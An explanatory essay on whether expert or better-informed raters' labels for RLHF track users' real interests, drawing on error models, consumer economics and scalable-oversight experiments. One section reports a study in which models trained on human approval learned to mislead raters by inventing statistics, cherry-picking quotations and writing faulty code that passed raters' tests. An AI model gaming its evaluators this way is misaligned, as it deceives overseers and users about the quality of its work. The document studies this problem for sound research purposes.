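# How to check whether informed-rater labels track users' real interests

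## What informed-rater labels are and what "bias-corrected" claims

An informed-rater label is a judgement of an AI assistant's response by someone who knows more about the matter than an ordinary user. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements, called labels, of which of two responses is better or how good a single response is. Most are ordinary labels, made by users or paid raters who see only the conversation. These people can be wrong about what will help, so researchers have proposed labels from experts, from raters who receive extra facts, and from raters who see how the advice turned out.

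The proposal includes the claim, often left implicit, that informed-rater labels are closer than ordinary labels to the user's real interests, meaning what is in fact good for the user. Theories differ on what is good for a person, but under most of them a rater can be mistaken about it. A label is bias-corrected if its systematic error, measured against those interests, is smaller than the ordinary label's. It is easy to show that informing raters changes their labels, but much harder to show that the change brings the labels closer to the user's interests.

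### From labels to an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and at this point it reproduces bad advice about as readily as good. Developers then shape it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, people rank several responses to the same prompt. Second, if more than one person ranked them, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any response a score that reflects how people would rank it. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

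Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with a pair from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI responses. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. From a large number of such pairs the reward model learns a score r for each response, on the assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

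P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A gap of half a point raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 62%, and a gap of 2 points raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. So if raters favour some kind of response for a bad reason, the reward model will give that kind of response a high score.

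The last step can then amplify the mistake, because it trains the language model to produce whatever scores well. The language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, and Liu and colleagues explain that developers limit this by adding a penalty for straying far from the model they started with. The penalty also limits real improvements. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and tune the assistant directly on the labels, so they depend on the labels just as much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that in production developers repeat the cycle continually, and that AI judges supply some of the labels, which risks passing on the judges' own biases.

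### Where ordinary labels go wrong

Sometimes the rater lacks the facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large effort to clean up preference data for reward models, describes pairs that people outside the relevant field could not easily rank. A rater who has never written a database query can tell which of two explanations reads better but may not know which query runs.

Raters also work fast, often on questions they have never considered. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same exchange in PRISM more than once. One of them gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, of harmfulness ratings, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different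 words. These inconsistencies did not average out. Annotators who were less consistent than the median rated content about 13 points less harmful, and dropping the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The response itself can also charm or mislead the person judging it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects evidence from earlier studies that automatic judges built to mimic human ratings favour longer responses, and that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are and prefer responses that agree with them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that an immediate rating, given as the conversation ends, partly reflects the user's forecast of how the advice will work out, which the assistant's own words can inflate. Adding more raters doesn't fix this, because a flattering response sways most of them in the same direction.

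### Who counts as informed

Suppose a user asks an assistant which aspirin to buy. Response A recommends Bayer, warmly and at some length, as the name people trust. Response B recommends the pharmacy's own brand, which has the same dose of the same active ingredient for about a third of the price. An ordinary rater may well prefer A.

A pharmacist who rates the pair is an expert rater, with knowledge that took years to acquire. The developer could instead keep the ordinary rater and provide extra facts, in this case the ingredient lists and prices. Or the developer could show the rater a consequence, for example that the user bought Bayer, the headache went away, and a week later the user noticed the cheaper packet. Real consequences take time to arrive, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate one. The rater reads the simulation before judging the response, which produces a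 hindsight-simulated label.

All these ways of informing a rater can add errors. Whoever picks the extra facts also decides what the rater will weigh, so a rater who sees only the two prices will think mostly about price. A single consequence may result more from luck than from the advice. Experts bring the convictions of their profession. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among experts rating mental-health responses to differing clinical philosophies, which more facts about the conversation would not settle.

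Coyne separates three roles for annotators that developers tend to confuse. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Expertise qualifies someone to give evidence, but it is almost irrelevant to exercising authority, for which a random sample of the population would be better qualified. Anyone who calls a label bias-corrected is therefore treating the rater as a source of evidence and assuming that there is a fact about the user's good that the rater can get right or wrong.

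Informed raters label differently from ordinary raters. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzes the 2,885 pairs of responses on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs. On 9.2% of them, or roughly 265 "discordant pairs", the two groups chose opposite winners. The AI judges Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so replacing ordinary raters with AI judges may well preserve the ordinary raters' leanings. But across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other half the time, and MultiPref has no separate measure of which group's labels served the user better.

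### The pharmacist's aspirin

Economists have faced a version of this problem for much longer. Standard welfare economics infers what is good for people from what they choose. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, spell out its premises: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, has one coherent and stable set of preferences, and chooses in line with them. But people's choices change with how the options are worded or displayed, and people regularly misjudge what they are buying. One way to address this is to look at what better-informed people pick when they face the same choice.

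*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) did this for headache remedies. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS was selling 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 store-brand tablets with the same dose and active ingredient for $1.99. The study matched purchases that American households scanned at home between 2004 and 2011 to surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. The average respondent correctly named the active ingredients of well-known brands 59% of the time, compared with 89% for pharmacists. The average consumer chose the national brand over the store brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

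Inferring a mistake from those two percentages requires a model. A shopper buys the national brand if they believe it is worth at least 4.30 dollars more to them, which is the difference in price. Suppose a shopper buys Bayer because they believe it is worth 5 dollars more. If it is really worth only 1 dollar more to them, they would be 3.30 dollars better off with the store brand. If it really is worth 5 dollars more, switching would leave them 70 cents worse off. The purchase is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is true. To learn the true worth, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that it is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers, so that everyone would do better to weigh the brands as an expert does. The inference therefore holds only if experts differ from other shoppers in what they know, and not in tastes or circumstances that affect the choice.

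The researchers tried to rule out explanations other than knowledge for why health workers bought more store-brand remedies. They compared products that matched on every attribute in the data except brand and package size, bought in the same chain, market and quarter, and they adjusted for income. Lawyers, who are similar to physicians in socioeconomic status but lack their medical knowledge, bought fewer store-brand remedies than physicians, pharmacists or nurses did. Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and thought store brands were just as safe, occupation made almost no difference, which is what one would expect if knowledge explained the gap. Health workers were not simply thriftier, since their occupation did not predict buying store-brand salt, sugar or baking soda. Chefs, by contrast, bought the store brand of those staples 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the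 average consumer.

That is good evidence for one narrow kind of purchase, but Bronnenberg and colleagues name two limits that also apply to AI labels. First, experts know more facts than other people, but they also know which facts matter and how to use them to reach a decision, and the data cannot separate these differences. Second, knowledge may change the value of the product itself. If believing in Bayer makes it relieve pain better, then telling the shopper the truth removes a real benefit.

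The assumption is harder to defend when the choice depends more on taste. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, apply the same idea to sugary drinks, with dietitians and nutritionists as the informed group. They distinguish decision utility, which people's actual choices maximise, from normative utility, which people would maximise if they were fully informed and free of bias. They predict from a survey of 18,000 households that Americans would buy 31 to 37% fewer sugary drinks if they had a dietitian's knowledge and perfect self-control. The estimate is valid only if people's unmeasured tastes are unrelated to their bias, which they call the "key weakness" of their approach. This condition may fail because people who never much liked soda, or who always cared about health, are more likely to study nutrition.

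Expert ratings of AI responses are a less reliable guide to users' interests than the pharmacists' purchases are to shoppers' interests. A pharmacist buying a headache remedy is treating her own headache with her own money, but when she rates an assistant's response she is judging for a stranger, whose budget, fears and patience she can only guess at from the conversation. She may value completeness and give a high mark to a response that the user would not finish reading. The economists could at least adjust the shopping data for income and place of purchase, but datasets of labels seldom include comparable information about either the rater or the user.

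### The error model

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for treating human feedback as a measurement process with systematic distortions, and asks what it can mean to recover a "true" preference that differs from the one a person expressed. A simple measurement model makes the question definite. Let v be the true difference in value between responses A and B for this user, positive if A is better. Then:

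ordinary label = v + b₁ + e₁

informed-rater label = v + b₂ + e₂

Here b is bias, the part of the error that raters of the same kind share and that doesn't shrink as the developer hires more of them. The e terms are noise, which varies from rater to rater and averages out. Calling the informed-rater label bias-corrected means that b₂ is smaller in magnitude than b₁, though not necessarily zero. Different tastes among the experts, a misleading choice of extra facts and an unrepresentative consequence all contribute to b₂.

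In the aspirin example, suppose ordinary raters, on average, put response A ahead of B by 2 points, and informed raters put A ahead by 0.5.

| True value of A over B | Error of the ordinary label | Error of the informed-rater label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (B is better) | +3 | +1.5 |
| +2 (A is better) | 0 | −1.5 |

If the truth is −1, because the tablets work equally well for this user and the more expensive ones waste money, informing the raters halved the error. But the labels would be the same if the truth were +2, because this user trusts Bayer and gets more relief from it. In that case, the ordinary label was exactly right and informing the raters created an error of 1.5.

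Subtracting one average label from the other cancels v and leaves b₂ − b₁. The shift of −1.5 is therefore the difference between two biases, and it is compatible with any true value. The midpoint between the two labels, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, so the informed-rater label is closer to the true value if v is below 1.25, and the ordinary label is closer if v is above it. In this notation, the pharmacist study sets b₂ to zero, which means assuming that the experts perceive the worth of the brands correctly and that the brands are worth the same to everyone else as they are to the experts.

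Labels with less bias can still train the assistant in the wrong direction. If the true value is −1, B is the better response, but informed raters still prefer A by half a point. On the reward model's scale, that means 62% of them would choose A, compared with 88% of ordinary raters. The label can fairly be called bias-corrected, but an assistant trained on it will still recommend Bayer, only less strongly. A study of only discordant pairs would miss this pair because both groups prefer A.

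*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) contains two theoretical results which suggest that even a cleverer analysis of the labels could not get around the problem without some further assumption. The results concern behaviour in general, which includes giving labels. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which captures what the person wants, together with a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The first result is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The second is that a preference for simple explanations does not help, because someone who wants Bayer and chooses sensibly is about as simple to describe as someone who wants to avoid Bayer and reliably chooses against their own wishes. To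 choose between such descriptions, an observer needs "normative assumptions", which observation cannot supply.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes, but misperceives a fixed share of them. For example, if a remedy works half the time and the user notices every success but mistakes 40% of the failures for successes, the remedy seems to work 70% of the time. The paper proves that if the same misperception applies to every option, the user's choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of a clear-sighted user in a world where the success rates really are that high. A method that uses only the choices can therefore do no better than guess which user made them. Confirmation bias, where the user discounts bad news more heavily the more confident they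 already are, is an exception. An observer can detect it by making the favoured option fail several times in a row and checking whether the user persists with it, since an unbiased user would give up. This works because the observer has fixed some of the outcomes and so knows something about the world beyond the user's choices.

### Reliability, validity and the criterion

For labels, that outside knowledge has to come from a criterion, which is a measure obtained independently of the label and used to check it. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, the degree to which repeated or parallel judgements agree, from validity, the degree to which a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. Checking a label against a criterion tests its validity. In the error model, noise lowers reliability, while a bias that all the raters share lowers validity without affecting reliability.

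The annotator who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 points was unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent ratings, but they will measure the wrong thing if the developer wanted to know whether the response gave comfort. No test of consistency will catch this. Neither of the two checks that Coyne finds in current practice establishes whether labels track users' interests. Agreement between annotators measures reliability, and comparison with the developer's "gold" labels shows whether annotators judge as the developer would, not whether the developer is right about users.

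Reliability still matters, because experts are expensive and a developer may be able to afford only one per item. Suppose again that the truth is −1, so that the bias is 3 for ordinary raters and 1.5 for experts, and that each rater's noise has a standard deviation of 3. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the noise variance divided by the number of raters. This is 9 + 0.9 = 9.9 for the average of ten ordinary raters and 2.25 + 9 = 11.25 for a single expert. On this item, the single expert's label therefore has the larger expected error, even though it is bias-corrected. Averaging four experts reduces the error to 4.5. "Bias-corrected" is thus a claim about a kind of label over many judgements, and a fair test needs enough raters of each kind to distinguish bias from noise.

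A good criterion is relevant to the user's interests. It is easy to verify whether a response names the right active ingredient, but if responses A and B both name it correctly, that check does not help determine which one the user needed.

Its errors should also be independent of the errors in the labels. Call the criterion C and the informed-rater label I. Averaged over many pairs of responses:

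mean of (I − C)² = mean of (I − v)² + mean of (C − v)² − 2 × mean of (I − v)(C − v)

The last term vanishes if the criterion's errors average zero and are unrelated to the label's. The middle term is the same for both labels. So a noisy but independent criterion adds the same amount to both labels' apparent error and, given enough pairs, still ranks them correctly. A criterion that shares the raters' bias can reverse the order. Suppose the truth is +2, and the criterion comes from a pharmacy handbook that, like the expert raters' judgments, leaves out a patient's trust in a brand. The criterion is then 0.5. The informed-rater label appears perfect, and the ordinary label appears to be off by 1.5 even though it has no error.

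The remaining requirement is coverage of the requests that matter. Beyond their two case studies, Bronnenberg and colleagues found that working in health care in a job other than pharmacist or physician was associated with buying more store brands in 43 of 50 health-related categories. Being a chef had the same association in only 148 of 241 food and drink categories, and the average effect was tiny. In most of those categories, chefs were also willing to pay for the national brand. The effect of knowledge, and hence the amount of bias to correct, depended on what people were buying. Labels can be expected to vary in the same way across requests. A check that finds expert labels closer to the truth on drug doses is weak evidence about expert labels on whether to leave a job or how to speak to a grieving friend, so a developer who trains on expert labels for all of these needs a criterion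 that covers them all.

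## Questions with verifiable answers

The simplest criterion is an answer key that raters don't see. To find out whether informed-rater labels are bias-corrected, a researcher has ordinary and informed raters judge the same responses, then scores both groups against the key. The facts given to informed raters must not include the answer, because a rater who has read it will agree with the key, and that agreement wouldn't be evidence of how the rater judges other questions.

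The usual measure is accuracy, the share of responses that a rater judges correctly. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the rater approves. Calibration is how closely raters' stated confidence matches how often they are right. The Brier score reflects both calibration and accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the probability a rater gave that their verdict was right and the result, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

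Suppose an assistant gives 100 responses, 60 correct and 40 wrong. Ordinary raters approve 57 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones, and always say they are 90% sure. Informed raters approve 47 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, and say they are 75% sure.

| Measure | Ordinary raters | Informed raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 25% |
| Correct responses rejected | 5% | 22% |
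| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The two kinds of label are equally accurate, but the informed raters make half as many false positives, each of which rewards the assistant for a mistake. They also reject more than a fifth of the correct responses, which could teach the assistant to hold back good answers. Having fewer false positives probably justifies that risk for drug doses but not for film trivia. The false positive rate means little without the accuracy, because a rater who rejected everything would have a false positive rate of zero.

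### Sandwiching

This kind of check has precedents in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed studying this problem with existing models that could outdo people at a particular task. The resulting design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts.

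*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the design in detail. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique they like except help from experts. Experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end. In an example from Cotra, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both good research and debunked claims.

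For their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests. MMLU is a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY asks about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. Those who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from only four people per test, because the design required the researchers to exclude the best of the five participants, who had outscored the model without help.

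Letting ordinary raters talk with a model costs little, but it may not make them informed enough to give good labels. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's. That strategy works because people and models know different things, so it will work less well as models learn more of what people know. It also doesn't require the skill that labelling depends on, which is telling a good response from a bad one. Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies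 it to people who want software but cannot fully specify or check it.

### Approval without correctness

Bowman and colleagues used a fixed model in their experiment, but in real training the model adapts to the labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after such training.

One task used QuALITY again. The model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. The rater then had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. The 35 raters were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of coding challenges, and the rater had 10 minutes to decide whether the program was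 correct. The 10 raters for this task were college students who knew Python and could write their own tests and run the code. The answer key was a set of tests, 34 per problem on average. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid raters more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' responses. The other used a task-specific reward model that imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated such arguments without a time limit. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

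| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval did not reflect better work. Raters judging the model trained on the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers at random. Harder questions cannot explain the rise in false positives, because Wen and colleagues computed those rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

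The raters were at least as careful after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote more varied tests after training. The model's errors had become harder to spot. It invented statistics or selected quotations to support wrong answers, and it argued more consistently. Its faulty programs were more tangled, and some passed every test the rater wrote. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could make such outputs more convincing. When Wen and colleagues trained on the answer key itself, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

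The task-specific reward came from people with no time limit, yet training on it raised false positives as much as training on the public votes did, so giving labellers extra time was evidently not enough. A label's score against an answer key also holds only for the model whose responses the raters judged, because training on the label can make it less valid. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024, and the study did not vary the raters' expertise or time limits, so it does not show how much better an informed rater would have done.

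### Better-equipped raters

Later experiments used stronger models and gave raters more resources. In the second of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right most of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They earned $17.50 per question, and some could earn another $15 for each correct answer. They were right about 74% of the time, and would have scored 75% if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written for checking its own answer, but it did not help.

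After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A separate group of ten, who never saw the answer, averaged 73%. Two of those ten outscored all 106 freelancers, although two others did very badly. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison raises the possibility that raters, who always see the response, look for reasons to agree with it.

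The kind of information raters receive also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to fact-check sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. On 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, raters were right 69.3% of the time when working alone and 73.3% of the time when shown the search results and quotations the AI had found. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall.

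The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the search results and quotations made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone. A finding that some facts improve labels therefore applies to raters at a particular skill level, and a developer would need to repeat the check as raters improve.

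Raters can also read the case for each side. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw arguments for both answers were more often right when the model was wrong, though not more accurate overall. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit with a newer model. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for rival statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. By design, about half of the judges started from a false belief about the topic. Reading the debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance. A single adviser arguing for one statement, which might be the false one, produced no improvement.

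None of these experiments trained a model on the labels, so they cannot show whether better-equipped raters would have withstood the training in Wen and colleagues' study. They do suggest that informing raters works best when the information lets them check the response against something else or includes the case against it, and that giving them the AI's own verdict mostly passes on the AI's errors.

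### The response and the user's conclusion

A rater may recognise a good response, yet the user may still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a researcher can also score the user's conclusion against an answer key. Bean, Payne and colleagues scored both responses and conclusions in a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

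Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly developing a severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in these situations. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

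Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who consulted the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

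In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many users did not include it in their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Some of the models' responses were also bad. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

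A doctor labelling a medical transcript could correctly approve a response for naming the right condition, even though the user came away with the wrong idea. To test labels against users' conclusions, a researcher could show each response to people in the user's position, ask what they would now do, and compare their answers with the answer key. A label would then count as accurate if it favoured the response that led more people to the right action.

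Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by a language model, which would be cheaper. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did, and varied much less. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult, and did not predict this at all when the task was to identify conditions. This matters for hindsight-simulated labels, which also depend on a model's prediction of what follows from a response. Models' exam scores did not reliably predict how well their users would do either. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on exam questions while their users scored below 20%. Newer models would very likely do better on the exams, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether their users would benefit. The participants were also not ill, and real patients might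 read more carefully, or less carefully if they were frightened.

### Errors in the key

The answer key can itself be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six sets of physics questions, including those in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI systems. The physicists audited 98 cases from the exam in which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The question or its key was at fault in 86 cases, the grading in 4, and the model in only 8. After the researchers removed the faulty questions and corrected the grading, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

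Some of the grading errors were trivial. In another of the six sets, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal. The rates in the audit do not apply to the whole exam, because the physicists looked only at questions the model had failed. They would have missed a faulty key that happened to match the model's answer. But those 86 questions alone are more than 40% of the 202 the researchers started with.

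Even specialists working on their own problems make such errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions from the physicists who contributed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but each time the contributors found a subtle error in their own solution, and the model's answer matched the corrected one.

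Even a low error rate in the answer key can distort a test of good raters. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of yes-or-no questions and an expert is also wrong on 3%, independently of the key. On 1,000 questions they will disagree about 58 times, and the expert will be right in half of those cases. The more accurate the raters, the larger the share of their apparent errors that are actually errors in the key. Someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the key should therefore re-examine the disagreements. They should also re-examine a sample of the agreements, because checking only the disagreements can raise the raters' scores but not lower them.

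Some keys are also less independent of the raters than they look. The correct answers in QuALITY come from three to five people who read without a time limit. Jain and colleagues took theirs from high-quality human raters, and the medical study relied on agreement among doctors. These keys are a kind of informed-rater label, so a key that doctors wrote can share the biases of the doctors whose labels it checks, like the pharmacy handbook in the aspirin example. Tests of whether a program works are more independent, because the program either produces the required output or doesn't, although people still choose which outputs to require.

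### What a correct answer leaves out

A response can match a perfect answer key and still serve the user badly. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit because of scuffed paint. Response A correctly explains that ordinary wear is no reason to keep it. Response B adds that the tenant has until Friday to file a claim. Both are correct, but the tenant may need B to get the money back. Similarly, someone in cancer treatment might ask what to eat and get a response that opens with an accurate survival rate they did not want to know. An experimenter who sets the user's goals and payoffs can mark such responses down, which isn't possible when checking them against a key that covers only the facts.

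This gap grows as models improve, because a key can be used to rank two responses only if one is right and the other wrong. If a model answers 98% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, two of its responses will differ in correctness on about 4% of questions. For the other 96%, we can't use the key to judge which label is better. A researcher can get more usable pairs by taking wrong responses from a weaker model, but then the test covers mistakes that the current assistant seldom makes.

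### Carrying accuracy over to other questions

Developers also want labels for many requests that have no answer key, such as how to tell a parent about a divorce. They hope that raters who judge better on checkable questions will judge better on these too, but the little direct evidence available is discouraging. Carro and colleagues tested whether reading a debate on one question helped judges with a different checkable question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a benefit that transfers. But the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no reason to think that the rise was more than chance. If an improvement does not reliably carry over to another question on the same topic, we should be cautious about assuming that it carries over to family advice.

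Chandra and colleagues give a similar warning about AI systems. Calculation comes late in research, after someone has decided what is worth asking, and in their experience models that calculate almost perfectly still show poor taste in choosing problems. They acknowledge that this is an impression, not a measurement. Rating advice involves a comparable step, because the rater has to work out what the user is trying to achieve before applying any expert knowledge. Some rating habits might even help on questions with verifiable answers and hurt on requests for advice. For example, a rater who rewards thoroughness will favour responses that contain the right fact somewhere, but may also favour eight paragraphs of advice for someone who needed two sentences.

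We trust informed raters on open questions because they know more, and knowing more should help most on questions with checkable answers. If informed raters do no better than ordinary ones on checkable questions, we can no longer presume that they do better elsewhere, and anyone who still wants to call their labels bias-corrected needs a different argument.

A developer therefore learns more when informed raters fail this test than when they pass it. Suppose a developer thinks it 60% likely that doctors' labels are closer than ordinary labels to users' real interests on open-ended health advice. If they are, doctors should almost certainly win on checkable medical questions too, say with 95% probability. If they are not, doctors may well win anyway because they know the facts, say with 70% probability. By Bayes' rule, a win raises the developer's confidence only from 60% to 67%, while a failure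 to win lowers it to 20%. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever doctors would probably pass the factual test either way.

Failing a test with verifiable answers is strong evidence against raters only if the test is fair. Raters who fail with three minutes per response might succeed with an hour, so the test should match the conditions in which they will produce the labels and cover subjects they are supposed to know. A failure also matters only if the raters are trusted for their knowledge. Parents of sick children might do worse than doctors on questions about drug doses but still be better judges of which response a frightened parent could act on. Their claim to be informed rests on having been in the user's position, and a test of medical facts is not evidence for or against that claim.

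## Tasks whose payoffs the experimenter sets

An answer key can't show which of two correct responses helps the user more. An experimenter can measure this by inventing the user's situation. The experimenter gives a participant a goal, such as buying the cheapest television that plays 3D films, and fixes in advance how much each outcome is worth. The participant consults an assistant and makes a choice, and the value of that choice is the participant's payoff. Ordinary and informed raters then judge the same conversations. The labels that follow the payoffs more closely have the smaller error on that task.

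### Induced values

Economists use tasks like this to study markets, where they need to know what a good is worth to each buyer but usually can't observe it. Smith (1976) set out induced value theory, the theory behind these tasks, in *Experimental economics*. The experimenter gives a worthless token a value by promising to buy it back. Suppose tokens cost $2 each, and a participant can redeem the first for $5 and the second for $3. Buying both earns $4, while buying only one earns $3. In a later chapter, Smith compares the token to a share in the carmaker Chrysler, which investors would have no reason to buy without a claim on the company's earnings and assets.

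The method assumes that people prefer more of the reward to less when they give up nothing to get it, which Smith calls nonsatiation. He also warns that people care about other things, including the effort of deciding and what other participants earn. Someone who would gain two cents by choosing carefully may sensibly prefer to finish early, and then the payoff no longer measures what is good for them, even within the experiment.

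### Dominated options

Choosing a dominated option is a mistake whatever a person's tastes. An option is dominated if another available option is at least as good in every respect the person could care about and better in at least one. Bayer aspirin is nearly dominated by cheaper generic aspirin, but a buyer who trusts the Bayer name may get more relief from it. An experimenter can construct options that rule out this kind of doubt.

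Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did so with two imaginary index funds that followed the same index. In each of six periods, participants received 100 units of play money, decided how much to put into a fund, and then picked a provider. Every 400 units were worth a pound at the end. Provider A took 2 units from every contribution and 9% of the final balance, while provider B took 6 units and 3%.

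Before any gains or losses on the index, a participant who contributes 45 units keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units with A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with B. The index multiplies both figures by the same factor, so A leaves this participant with more units whether the market rises or falls, and their appetite for risk doesn't affect which option is better. A participant who contributes 100 units does better with B, keeping 91.2 units compared with 89.2 with A.

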